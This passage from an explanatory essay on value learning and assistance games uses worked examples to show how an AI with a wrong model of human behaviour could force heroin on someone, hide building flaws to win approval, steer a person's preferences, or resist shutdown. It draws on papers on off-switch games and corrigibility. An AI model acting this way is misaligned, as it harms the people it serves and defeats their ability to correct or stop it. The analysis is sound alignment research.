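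There is also a logical difficulty, which Armstrong compared to a puzzle of the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman defined "grue" as green until a certain date and blue afterwards, and "bleen" as the reverse. The definitions look contrived, but someone who grew up with those words would have to define "green" as grue until that date and bleen afterwards. Utility functions behave the same way. U(++,-) looks like a compound of U(++) after a forced dose and U(-) otherwise. But if one takes U(++,-) and U(-,++) as basic, then

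U(-) = I × U(-,++) + (1 − I) × U(++,-)

and the plain dislike of heroin is the compound. No utility function is compound in every vocabulary, so the designer has to choose a vocabulary before the ban means anything. Armstrong was not sure that simplicity could make the choice, since something that only tries to stimulate its opioid receptors seems a good deal simpler than a human being.

### Economists who explain addiction with fixed tastes

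Some economists have deliberately assumed what Armstrong's AI assumes by mistake, that an addict's tastes never change. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, suppose that people use heroin to produce euphoria and that each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce. Someone who insists on having euphoria will then use more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria. They acknowledge that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, develop the idea into a model of people who plan ahead, in which past use of a harmful drug increases the desire for more but lowers the utility of any given amount. They argue that this differs in more than language from a theory of changing preferences, because their addict follows one consistent plan, whereas in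 many rival theories different personalities fight for control. Strong craving can accompany low utility in their model, so fixed tastes and perfect rationality do not by themselves recommend forcing heroin on anyone. Gruber and Koszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, change one assumption, giving smokers preferences that are inconsistent over time. The new model still predicts the forward-looking behaviour that economists had tested for, but it implies that the best cigarette tax is at least a dollar a pack higher. A government choosing between the two models is in much the same position as the AI choosing between μ and μ′.

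### Normative assumptions

To get further, the AI needs a *normative assumption*, a premise about which behaviour counts as evidence of what a person really wants. The response model μ′ contains one, since it doesn't count craving after a forced dose as evidence. So does the rule that desperate seeking means great enjoyment. Because the AI needs some such assumption, the designer can only choose between better and worse ones.

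People constantly infer each other's preferences from behavior. If a woman orders Sichuan hot pot, praises it and comes back with friends, we conclude that she likes it. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* asks what we would conclude if the restaurant belonged to a mobster to whom she owed money, or to her boss, her probation officer or her child. Most people would discount her praise in each case, to different degrees and for different reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree that someone is irrational, even though the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. They infer that people share assumptions not learned from observation, and suggest building some of these into the AI.

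But people only partly agree on how to interpret behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which American and Indian adults explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite experiments in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Asking the person about her own values does not solve the problem, because her answers can change with the order of the questions.

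Another candidate is to assume that people are nearly rational and let the data correct the details. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) tries to learn people's systematic biases by starting with a noisily rational planner and adjusting it to fit a biased agent. Armstrong and Mindermann called an early version promising. For heroin, however, this starting point favours the wrong explanation. A rational planner with U(++,-) already fits the behaviour perfectly, so the data give the AI no reason to adjust it.

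The AI might also look at how a person reaches her decisions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a strong hand. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing. The two utility functions are exact opposites here, yet either could lead her to call. If she wants the money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. If she wants to lose, she estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below a half. Anyone who could read her algorithm would know which she wanted, provided that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represented that. With a human, someone would first have to work out what each brain process represents.

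Some critics doubt that people have underlying preferences that a normative assumption could help recover. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, discusses the economist Robert Sugden's objection to attempts to recover "latent" preferences, which people would supposedly reveal if they were free of error. Sugden argues that these attempts rely on a problematic picture of a rational agent inside each person. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) goes further and treats rationality as a social norm that people learn. On this theory, people construct their preferences from memory, social context and their sense of identity, so their behaviour does not come from a fixed utility function that inverse reinforcement learning could recover.

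Armstrong concedes part of this. He has described dividing a person into a planner and a utility function as a stance an observer takes in order to satisfy her preferences, not a natural fact about the world. If he is right, two careful designers could build in different normative assumptions and reach different conclusions about what the same person wants, and no further fact about her would settle which designer was wrong.

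## How large an error in the response model does harm

Whatever normative assumption a designer chooses, the resulting response model will be wrong somewhere, because nobody has an exact account of how people act on what they want. The designer therefore needs to know how much error the AI can tolerate. The error in the heroin model is extreme. After a forced dose, μ assigns zero probability to a person with U(-) desperately seeking heroin, yet she is certain to do it. Research on smaller errors has produced one reassuring result and one alarming one.

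### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct response model leads to a nearly correct utility function. In their set-up, a person with parameter θ* acts according to a true response model μ′. The AI watches her in various states, assumes μ instead, and adopts the estimate θ̂ that makes her actions most probable under μ. They assume that the data would single out θ* if the AI used μ′, which sets aside most of the previous section's difficulties. They measure the error in μ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

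D(μ′ ‖ μ) = Σ_h μ′(h) ln [μ′(h) / μ(h)]

This is zero if the two models agree, and infinite if the person ever does something that has probability zero under μ, as in the heroin model.

The paper's first theorem applies to any problem with a continuous range of actions, any assumed model and any set of observations. However small a divergence we allow between the assumed and true models, some true model stays within that limit in every state and for every θ, makes the observed actions the person's most likely ones, and still leaves the AI with a badly wrong estimate. As published, the theorem puts the squared error above half the largest possible squared distance between two parameters. That can't hold in general, because an estimate in the middle of a range is at most half the range away from any point in it, so the squared error is at most a quarter of the range squared. The method of proof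 does give an error of about half the range or more, which is still large.

In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She likes high numbers if θ is near 1 and low numbers if θ is near 0. She picks a number very close to 1, so an AI that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that θ is near 1. But suppose people with θ near 0 wildly overrate a tiny range of numbers around the one she picked. If she is one of them, the AI's estimate of θ is off by almost the whole distance from 0 to 1. This can happen even when the AI's response model is nearly identical to the true one, because the overrated range can be extremely narrow. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, since the overrating has to fall exactly on the actions the AI happens to observe.

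Their second theorem rules out such spikes by requiring μ and μ′ to be *strongly log-concave* in θ, with a constant c. On average over the data the AI might see,

E ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E_s [ D(μ′(· | s, θ*) ‖ μ(· | s, θ*)) ]

The average on the right weights each state by how often the person visits it. Halving the average error in the model halves the bound.

Strong log-concavity means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c. So once an action starts to become less likely as θ rises, it cannot become more likely again. If θ measures how much someone likes chocolate, for example, raising it should never make them switch back to vanilla. Even ordinary planning can break this rule. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid where moving up from the centre is the best choice when θ is below 4 or above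 6, but not in between.

Suppose, for example, that someone chooses between chocolate and vanilla by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, and that θ, the extra value of chocolate to her, lies between −2 and 2. If p is her probability of choosing chocolate, the curvature is p(1 − p). Its minimum, at the ends of the range, is about 0.105, so 2/c is about 19. Now suppose she actually picks chocolate half the time, while μ predicts 57 per cent for someone with her tastes. The divergence is about 0.01, so the bound allows an error in θ of up to 0.43. The actual error is 0.28, because she mildly prefers chocolate but the AI concludes that she has no preference.

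For some common biases, Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence by the size of the bias. If the person's discount factor is γ′ and the AI assumes γ, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest payoff) × |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

With five actions, payoffs of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula gives 500, which guarantees nothing useful. The formula shows that the error goes to zero as the two discount factors converge, but only experiments can show what happens when they differ by a realistic amount.

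In the gridworld experiments, a simulated person crosses an eight-by-four grid towards a goal worth θ = 3. The grid also contains lava and a stopping point worth 1, and 30 per cent of her moves go astray. The AI knows everything except θ. Some simulated people underestimate the chance of going astray and others discount the future too heavily, but the AI assumes they do neither. In all three layouts, small divergences between the AI's model and the person's behaviour produced small errors in the estimate of θ, and the errors grew less than proportionally.

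The other experiments used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a craft onto a landing pad. Here θ is the pad's horizontal position, which the AI estimates from the way people fly. The pattern was the same for simulated players who misjudged their thrusters and for players still learning the game. The researchers also recorded ten people, who tended to allow too little for gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a model to imitate these ten people, then shifted the AI's assumptions step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation. The error in its estimate of θ shrank as they did so. That is encouraging, but each step mixed in more of the right answer, and a designer who improves a model by guesswork doesn't have that answer to mix in.

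### When a tiny error can reverse the answer

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow any utility function, not just one described by a few well-behaved parameters. They ask which true response models would still lead an AI with unlimited data to a utility function that correctly identifies the best plans, or one that correctly ranks all plans. Besides perfect and Boltzmann rationality, they consider *maximal causal entropy*, under which a person trades payoffs against keeping her choices as random as possible.

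| What the AI assumes about her | When it still finds her best plans | When it still ranks all plans correctly |
|---|---|---|
| She is perfectly rational | Only if the assumption is exactly right and she shows every action that is best | Never, even if the assumption is right |
| She is Boltzmann-rational | If every action has some chance and her best actions are always the likeliest | If only β is wrong |
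| She maximises causal entropy | No simple condition | If only the weight on randomness is wrong |

The AI in the heroin model makes the assumption in the top row, which tolerates no error. The Boltzmann assumption tolerates much more, but it still requires the person's best actions to be her most likely ones, and they are not after a forced dose. None of the three assumptions tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of what actions lead to.

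This test treats a slight error and a disastrous one alike. Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) therefore measures how differently two utility functions rank plans, from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for opposite rankings. Unrelated functions are about 0.5 apart. If the AI has even a slightly wrong discount factor or transition rule, it cannot guarantee an error below 0.5.

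The cause is the ambiguity described in the previous section, where changes to the payoffs cancel and leave behaviour unchanged. They cancel only at the right discount factor. Suppose a person can travel to a destination directly or by way of a stop. Take any utility function for the trip, then add 950 to the payoff for reaching the stop and subtract 1,000 from the payoff for the next leg. If her discount factor is 0.95, she behaves the same with either function, because 950 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 0. At 0.96 the sum is −10, which is enough to make the direct route better if the two routes were otherwise nearly equal. An AI that assumes 0.96 therefore cannot tell from her behaviour which function she has, even though it calculates a different best route for each. Scaling up both changes makes the gap as large as we like.

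The 2024 paper also shows that when behaviour varies continuously with the utility function, as it does under the Boltzmann rule, a small error in the observed behaviour can cause the largest possible error in the inferred ranking. With β = 1, someone who values tea above coffee by 0.01 picks tea 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75 per cent of the time. A small error in the observed frequency can therefore reverse the ranking. Skalse and Abate accept that such faint preferences are not very worrying on their own. But requiring all utility functions to have the same overall size does not remove the problem, because payments that cancel can make up nearly all of that size.

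The two groups disagree partly because they measure different things. The two tea and coffee drinkers are very close together by Hong and colleagues' measure but as far apart as possible by Skalse and Abate's, which compares rankings. Multiplying a utility function by 1,000 moves it a long way by the first measure and not at all by the second. Comparing rankings is better for an AI that will act on what it infers, though it doesn't account for how little may be at stake.

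The two papers also require different guarantees. Hong and colleagues average over data and states, and need μ to be accurate only for the person's actual θ*. Skalse and Abate require a small error for every possible utility function, so a single contrived pair is enough for a response model to fail. Skalse and Abate also object that strong log-concavity is an opaque condition and that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether it usually holds.

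Both results can be true of the same mistake. In the gridworld, the AI assumed the wrong discount factor but made only small errors, because the value of the goal was the only unknown, and no value of the goal reproduces the trick with 950 and 1,000. Skalse and Abate likewise note that their result about discounting can fail if the utility function rewards only a single transition. So the danger depends on which utility functions the AI considers plausible. A low prior on the contrived ones helps as long as some more probable function also fits the behaviour, but in the heroin model none does.

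### Learning people's errors from data

A designer who cannot write down an accurate response model might let the AI learn one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using twelve kinds of simulated people who move around fourteen-by-fourteen grids. One kind plans perfectly. Five others give in to nearby temptations, take long detours to avoid them, look only a few steps ahead, or have too much or too little confidence in where their moves will lead. The other six are noisy versions of these. The AI has to infer what the squares are worth, and its score is the percentage of the available utility it would collect by acting on its conclusions.

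A neural network modeled the person's planner. In one method, the AI trained the network on 7,000 examples with known utility functions, then used it to infer the utility functions in 1,000 others. In another, the AI had no such examples, so the researchers first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the utility functions together. They also tried skipping that first step.

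| Method | Average score | Score for the perfect planner | Correct predictions of the perfect planner's moves on new grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0 | 87.3 | 61.3% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from known utility functions | 89.5 | 86.9 | 62.0% |
| Learn both together, starting from perfect rationality | 86.4 | 88.5 | 63.6% |
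| Learn both together from no starting point | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4% |

On average, learning did better than either fixed assumption, and a wrong assumption could greatly reduce the score. An AI that assumed perfect rationality scored 8.5 with a Boltzmann-rational person. However, the network plans only approximately. With the right assumption and exact planning, the score for the perfect planner was 98.1, and Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the gain from learning.

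The bottom row shows the same thing about prediction as the heroin model, but in an actual experiment. The AI that assumed nothing about rationality best predicted where people would go, but its estimate of what they wanted was nearly worthless.

The two methods that worked depend on the assumption that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and in the case of heroin it is the point in dispute. An AI that had learned from a person's ordinary life how she turns wishes into actions would assume that she acts on her craving after a forced dose in the same way.

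More recent work estimates preferences and flaws jointly, but researchers choose the possible flaws in advance. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) does this for three language models that play games about shared resources. Five parameters describe a player's flaws: how reliably it picks the better option, how heavily it discounts the future, how often it looks only one step ahead, how prone it is to repeat itself, and how often it chooses at random. A player that contributes little to a common fund may care little about others or may fail to think ahead, and the method assigns a probability to each explanation.

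The researchers had told the players what to value, so they could compare the estimates with the instructions. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games. But when they told players to care only about the environment, the estimated weight on the environment, which should have been 1, averaged 0.98 in one game and 0.42 in another. Either the players in the game with the lower average ignored their instructions or the estimates were wrong, and the researchers can't tell which from the choices alone. Players without instructions seemed to value a partner's payoff about as much as their own in one-off choices, and hardly at all in the games.

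A response model for heroin would need to represent human flaws that change with the situation. Two papers move in this direction. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) adds attention to a model of how people plan, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) concerns people whose foresight varies from state to state.

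### Options the person never had

Every response model also includes a list of what the person could have done instead. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught her eye and she never noticed the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes she compared the two infers that she prefers flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

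In one experiment, simulated people each showed a robot a route across a grid, and the robot had a mistaken list of the routes available to them. Each kind of mistake was tested in 24 cases, and the loss was measured against a robot with the right list. The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake. The average was also close to zero when the best route was both available to the person and on the robot's list. When the best route was on the robot's list but not available to the person, the average loss was 0.23 if the list included all the person's real options. If the list was missing some of them, the average rose to 2.06, and the worst case was 24.7. The largest losses came when the route the person picked was the worst on the robot's list, which led the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wanted.

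The machine that moved the tea to a high shelf made this kind of mistake, because its response model still counted the tea as freely available. By moving the tea, it had also created the conditions for the mistake. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards long lists of options. This makes sense if people occasionally overlook an option, but it is bad advice for a machine that can take options away.

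### Situations that only the agent creates

Hong and colleagues' bound has the same gap. It averages the model's error over the states a person visits while the AI watches her. An AI that also acts can put her in states she would never have reached by herself, and these count for little or nothing in the average.

Suppose that μ is right about everything except forced doses. To keep the numbers finite, let μ give a person who dislikes heroin a 1 per cent chance of seeking it desperately after a forced dose, when in fact she is certain to. The divergence after a forced dose is then ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6. If one in a thousand of the AI's observations follows a forced dose, the average divergence is 0.0046, less than half the figure in the chocolate example. If the AI starts forcing a dose before every observation, the average rises to 4.6. The response model is the same in both cases, and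 a designer who had checked it against ordinary life would have had good reason to trust it.

Compound utility functions also break the theorem's other condition. When left alone, a person with U(++,-) acts only on the second entry, so in that state the curve of log-probability against the first entry is flat. No c above zero satisfies the condition, so the theorem gives no bound. Yet the first entry largely determines whether the AI forces heroin on her. Banning compound functions could restore the bound, but then her safety would depend on the ban, which has the difficulties already described.

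An error in μ does more harm when the agent searches for the best action. Suppose the agent can predict how people would respond to a thousand different interventions, and μ interprets 999 of the responses correctly. If the remaining intervention makes people behave as though they were overjoyed when they are not, the agent will choose that intervention, even though the average error may be tiny. Hong and colleagues do not claim to prevent this. They bound the error in θ but not the loss from acting on it, because in some environments a small error in θ causes a large loss.

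A designer who instead required μ to be accurate in every state the AI can bring about could not check that requirement, because the theorem measures the error in μ at the person's true θ*. The researchers could measure it in Lunar Lander because they knew where the landing pad was, but nobody knows θ* for a person who has just had heroin forced on her. The designer can only compare predictions with behaviour, and by that test μ combined with U(++,-) has no error.

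## Whether the person's choices and objections can stop the agent

In the heroin model the person acts only after the drug, so she never gets to refuse it. To address this, a designer could make the AI offer her choices, ask for her approval or listen to her objections before it acts. In 2016, researchers at a colloquium of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment non-profit, discussed three cases in which choosing or approving does not help. In each case the AI has an accurate model of the world and gives the best utility function a positive prior probability, but it goes wrong because it assumes that whatever she does is the best move in the cooperative game.

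### Choosing and approving

People sometimes have circular preferences, especially between risky options. Suppose someone picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Offered all three, she picks A, B and C in the proportions 1:2:3. The AI decides which options to show her. It considers two utility functions equally likely. A is worth 0 in both. B is worth 10 and C is worth 5 in one, and B is worth 5 and C is worth 10 in the other. Showing all three options lowers the score by 1. The scores below assume that she always picks the best option on offer.

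| Options shown | Expected score | What she actually picks |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | 10 | B |
| All three | 9 | C half the time, B a third, A a sixth |
| A and B | 7.5 | A |
| A and C | 7.5 | C |

The AI shows her B and C, she picks B, and it concludes that B is worth 10. If it allows for mistakes by assuming that she picks the better option 80 per cent of the time, five such choices raise the odds that B is worth 10 from even to about 1,000 to 1. Without the small extra penalty for showing all three options, the AI would have shown her all of them, and she would have picked C more often than B, and sometimes A, which is worthless under both functions. The penalty therefore determines what the AI comes to believe about her, because it keeps the AI from seeing the choices that would have contradicted its conclusion. This happens even if the AI can forecast all her choices, because it plans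 using its response model and, unlike the AI in the heroin model, does not treat its forecasts as evidence about her.

In the second case, a person wants to solve a mathematical puzzle but can't do it without a hint, which the AI could give her. The AI assumes that she plays optimally and therefore that she could solve the puzzle alone if she wanted to. When she gives up, it concludes that she did not want the solution. Suppose the solution is worth 10 to her if she wants it and 0 if she doesn't, and giving a hint subtracts 1. The AI calculates that a hint would lower the outcome's value from 10 to 9 if she wants the solution and from 0 to −1 if she doesn't, so it never gives one. If its response model accounted for her limits, the AI would treat her giving up as no evidence either way, and it would offer the hint whenever it thought the chance that she wanted the solution was above one in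 ten.

In the third case, the AI builds a house, and she can approve it or veto it by having it torn down. If the AI builds openly, the house is flawless 80 per cent of the time and she can see any flaws. The AI can instead build the house to hide any flaws, which always works. An openly built house that she approves is worth 10 to her, and any house she rejects is worth 0. Approving a house built to hide its flaws is worth −100 to her if she hates being manipulated and +11 if she loves it, and the AI doesn't know which is true.

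Building openly scores 0.8 × 10 = 8. The AI assumes that a person who hates manipulation would reject the deceptive house, so at even odds that she hates or loves manipulation, that house scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 11 = 5.5. Building openly is therefore better for a single house. But the AI expects to learn from her verdict which kind of person she is, and it can use that knowledge on later houses. Over n houses, building openly every time scores 8n, while starting with a deceptive house scores 5.5 + 9.5(n − 1), which is higher when n is at least 3. In that case, the AI hides the flaws in the first house. She approves because she cannot see them, and the AI concludes that she loves manipulation. It keeps hiding flaws and counts 11 for each house, while she may be losing 100. With a correct model of her responses, the AI would predict her approval in either case, and the deceptive house would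 score 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 11 = −44.5.

### The open window

In a gentler example from Armstrong, the AI only makes suggestions. A person is in a room with a closed window. She values having it closed at 2 and open at 1. The AI can directly suggest that she open the window or keep it closed. It can also suggest that she watch a video about mountain climbing, which will make her want fresh air and value the open window at 4, or that she look up the local pollution figures, which will frighten her and make her value the closed window at 3. The AI suggests the video, and she opens the window herself.

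She would endorse the result of either indirect suggestion, even though those results are opposite. The AI therefore can't use her endorsement to determine which suggestion was better for her. As with the forced dose, it can't infer the figures of 4 and 3 from her behaviour either.

Armstrong argued that telling the AI to serve the preference she started with would not solve the problem, because the AI does not know that an open window after the video is the same thing as an open window without it. The two worlds differ in many small ways, and the AI's main task is to learn which differences matter. If it assumes that she makes no errors, the video leads to an outcome she values more, and nothing counts as manipulation. If it attributes enough error to her, it can conclude that she wanted the window open all along and had failed to show it. The designer hopes that the AI will settle between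 these extremes and conclude that the video changed nothing that matters. Armstrong wanted it to get there by respecting her *meta-preferences*, her preferences about what she should want and how her wants should form. He was sceptical that an assistance game would do this, because the AI in such a game learns from her decisions about windows and gives no special weight to her views on being influenced.

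### Saying no in advance

Charlie Steiner gave the best defence of assistance games, in the comments on *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* He thought the heroin story described ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. In an assistance game the person is cooperating with the machine, so if a second dose of heroin were really best for her, she would try to tell it so. Likewise, if she did not want the first dose, she would say "don't".

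Neither Steiner nor Armstrong put numbers on this, but some can be worked out using the heroin model. Her behaviour within each branch doesn't show whether she prefers the branch with the forced dose, but an advance refusal is evidence about that. Suppose the AI has narrowed her utility function down to two candidates. The first, U(++,-), scores force at 2 and leaving her alone at 1. The second is the same function with 2 subtracted after a forced dose, so it scores them at 0 and 1. At even odds both actions score 1. Now suppose the AI can ask her first, and assumes that her answer matches her real ranking 80 per cent of the time. If she refuses, the probability of the first function falls to 0.2 and force scores 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the AI leaves her alone. If she agrees, force scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The AI therefore has a reason to ask, since asking raises its expected score from 1 to 0.5 ×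 1.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3.

So a refusal that the AI interprets as rational does count against forcing the dose, but how much depends on what the AI believed beforehand. If answers are 80 per cent reliable, a refusal stops the AI only if the AI gave the second function a prior probability above 0.2. If they are 99 per cent reliable, the threshold is 0.01. Armstrong's original 25 functions do not include the second one, so an AI limited to those and certain of U(++,-) would have to treat "don't" as a verbal mistake.

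In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong agreed that the chance to say "don't give me heroin" makes an assistance game slightly safer, but he thought this advantage would disappear as the AI got better at predicting people. The AI could learn that people refuse heroin before trying it and accept it afterwards, which wordings of the question reverse each answer, and that the first answer is easier to reverse than the second. It could then predict whether a person would object before she said anything. Even if it had already asked her about heroin and was bound by her answer, it would have learned that people can be pushed into endorsing things they would want to avoid, and it could look for another such case that nobody had thought to ask about.

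This reply assumes more than good prediction. An AI that already knows how she would answer every wording learns nothing by asking, so it cannot change its own beliefs by choosing a favourable wording. Suppose it knows that she would refuse heroin under nine wordings and consent under one. If it assumes that the wording doesn't affect what she wants, and that each answer is independently 80 per cent reliable, the ten answers together favour her not wanting heroin by 4⁸, or about 65,000 to 1. The AI goes wrong if it treats every answer as a perfect report of what she wants in that situation. It then has to conclude that she wants heroin whenever she is asked in the tenth way, so it uses that wording.

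In a separate analysis of the formal game, he suggested that her first move might carry information about her meta-preferences. If the AI's first action can change which utility function she will pursue afterwards, the AI could learn from her first action which of the two she would rather have. This would require her to know that the AI might manipulate her and to have enough bandwidth to express the preference, which are both demanding requirements. If the AI has a thousand possible interventions, she would need a thousand yes-or-no answers to rule on each, and if she states a general rule instead, the AI has to interpret it. The timing is also a problem, because both players in the standard assistance game move at the same time, so the AI would not see her first move until it had made its own.

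### The off switch

An order to stop is the bluntest objection a person can make. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, argue that a machine uncertain about her utility function will welcome such an order. The machine is considering an action worth U to her. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the action and let her decide. If q(U) is the probability, under the response model, that she lets the action go ahead, then the gain from letting her decide is

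Δ = E[q(U) U] − max{E[U], 0}

A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Δ is then never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to both signs of U. Being switched off serves the machine's own objective, because the person does it only when the action would have harmed her.

In Taylor's heroin example, the person has a 40 per cent chance of gaining 5 from the drug and otherwise loses 5. Giving her the drug scores −1, switching off scores 0, and asking her scores 0.4 × 5 = 2 if she is rational. If her answers are right only 80 per cent of the time, asking scores 0.4 × 0.8 × 5 − 0.6 × 0.2 × 5 = 1, which is still the best score. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the machine asks only if it rates her as more likely to be right than its own best guess. If it put the probability that she liked heroin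 at 95 per cent, it would ask her only if it rated her as more than 95 per cent reliable, and would otherwise give her the drug without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general version for a machine whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[q′(U)] − |m| Pr(C)

Here q′, the slope of q, measures how strongly her decision tracks what is good for her, and C is the event that she overrides the machine's best guess. The second term is the loss the machine would expect if the switch were triggered at random. Uncertainty and a belief in her good judgement make the machine defer, while confidence in its own estimate makes it resist. Resistance is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

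A designer could make the machine defer more by making it less certain, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. In their simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted, and the loss from extra uncertainty grew with the number of actions it could choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff, in which a machine that is too certain overrules an irrational person and one that is too uncertain defers so often that it is of little use.

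The AI in the heroin model is certain that forcing the dose on the person is better for her. If it also assumes that she is perfectly rational, it expects her to agree, so it is indifferent between asking and not asking. If it allows for any chance that she will choose wrongly, it prefers not to ask, because it believes she could only refuse by mistake.

### Shutdown buttons on a faulty machine

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that people want an off switch for when the machine has gone wrong, while the off-switch theorem assumes that the machine's beliefs are right. In Carey's game, the machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. One machine in ten has a sign error in its utility function that it does not allow for, and it believes the risky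 action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

The person can order the machine to take the safe action. But the faulty machine rates the risky action as better whatever θ is, so under its response model an order to take the safe action can only be one of her rare slips. She loses 50 in the 5 per cent of games where the machine is faulty and θ is 1. This lowers her average payoff by 2.5, which is more than all the other games together can add to it.

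Carey then tries four ways of adding a shutdown button and compares the results with four conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015 for a *corrigible* machine, meaning one that lets people correct it or switch it off.

| Design | What happens | Condition it violates |
|---|---|---|
| The machine decides whether to obey the button | The faulty machine ignores it | It should have a reason to shut down when told to |
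| The machine must obey, but can take a route that avoids the button | The faulty machine takes that route | It should have no reason to prevent the order |
| Shutting down earns the machine 100 | Faulty and sound machines both shut themselves down | It should have no reason to press its own button |
| Shutting down earns as much as carrying on would have | The faulty machine accepts shutdown if avoiding the button costs 0.01, and avoids it if that earns 0.01 | Any agents it builds should obey the button too |

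Forced obedience works well as long as the machine cannot bypass the shutdown button. The person orders the safe action, shuts the machine down if it disobeys, and averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Carey concludes that a small, carefully verified module should handle shutdown, so that shutdown still works when the prior or the utility function is wrong. The rest of the machine must have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and preferably should have a slight incentive to keep it.

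The error in Carey's example is in the utility function, but a wrong prior or response model would cause the same trouble. In the heroin case, a verified button would protect the person only if she could press it before the dose. The AI expects to gain 1 by forcing heroin on her, so it has a reason to act before she can object. After the dose, she asks for more and doesn't want to press the button. The approved house and the open window are even harder cases, because the person could stop the AI at any point but sees no reason to.

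Checking the machine's predictions does not guarantee that she can stop it either. Under one proposal, the machine follows her orders for a trial period and defers to her permanently if it predicted those orders badly. Carey imagines a machine that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. She chooses the good action every time, and the machine scores its predictions as perfect. After the trial it always performs the bad one, so if the good action was shutting down, she can no longer shut it down.

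### Longer games and costly questions

In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave relax three other assumptions of the off-switch game: that it lasts one round, that the person is rational and that asking her carries no penalty. Suppose the game has 100 rounds and the machine has two possible actions. It proposes the first, and she tells it to shut down. It correctly infers that the first action is bad for her, but with 99 rounds left it does better to stay on and propose the second. Giving her a third answer, "wait", solves this, because telling it to shut down then means that she wants neither action.

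Over many rounds, the machine also has to propose long plans, which people find hard to judge. If it knows that she wrongly rejects one good plan in ten, it may sometimes overrule her. It could ask her about one small step at a time, but a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be useless. When questions are a burden, the best machine sometimes acts without asking. Freedman and Gleave find it somewhat reassuring that when their machines fail, they usually pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan she has just rejected.

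A commenter replied that the main danger is a wrong model of her mistakes rather than her irrationality itself, since a machine that knew exactly how she was irrational could still learn from her. The commenter also doubted that small steps are safe to approve, because nobody could judge a plan by inspecting the individual bits a machine sends over the internet. One author agreed that errors in the response model are a severe problem and doubted that anyone could eliminate them. Gleave gave the example of an AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. If he asks for chocolate, it may decide that he is biased against admitting he likes vanilla.

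Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records a disagreement between Stuart Russell, a co-author of the assistance-game papers, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI about how an AI could get into this state. Yudkowsky argued that uncertainty gives an AI a reason to consult people only while it expects to learn from them. An AI that foresees the end of its learning will resist shutdown now, collect the remaining evidence, and then pursue whatever its learning rule has led it to, which may be terrible for people if the rule is wrong. Russell replied that an AI could become certain of a very bad utility function only if its prior had given every other function probability zero. An AI with a broader prior, he said, would stay cautious and ask permission before doing anything that might cause harm.

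The heroin model is a counterexample to Russell's reply as he stated it, because the AI's prior included the person's real utility function, U(-), but the response model then ruled that function out. Russell's argument therefore works only if the AI is uncertain about both what people want and how they express it.

### Recent work on correction

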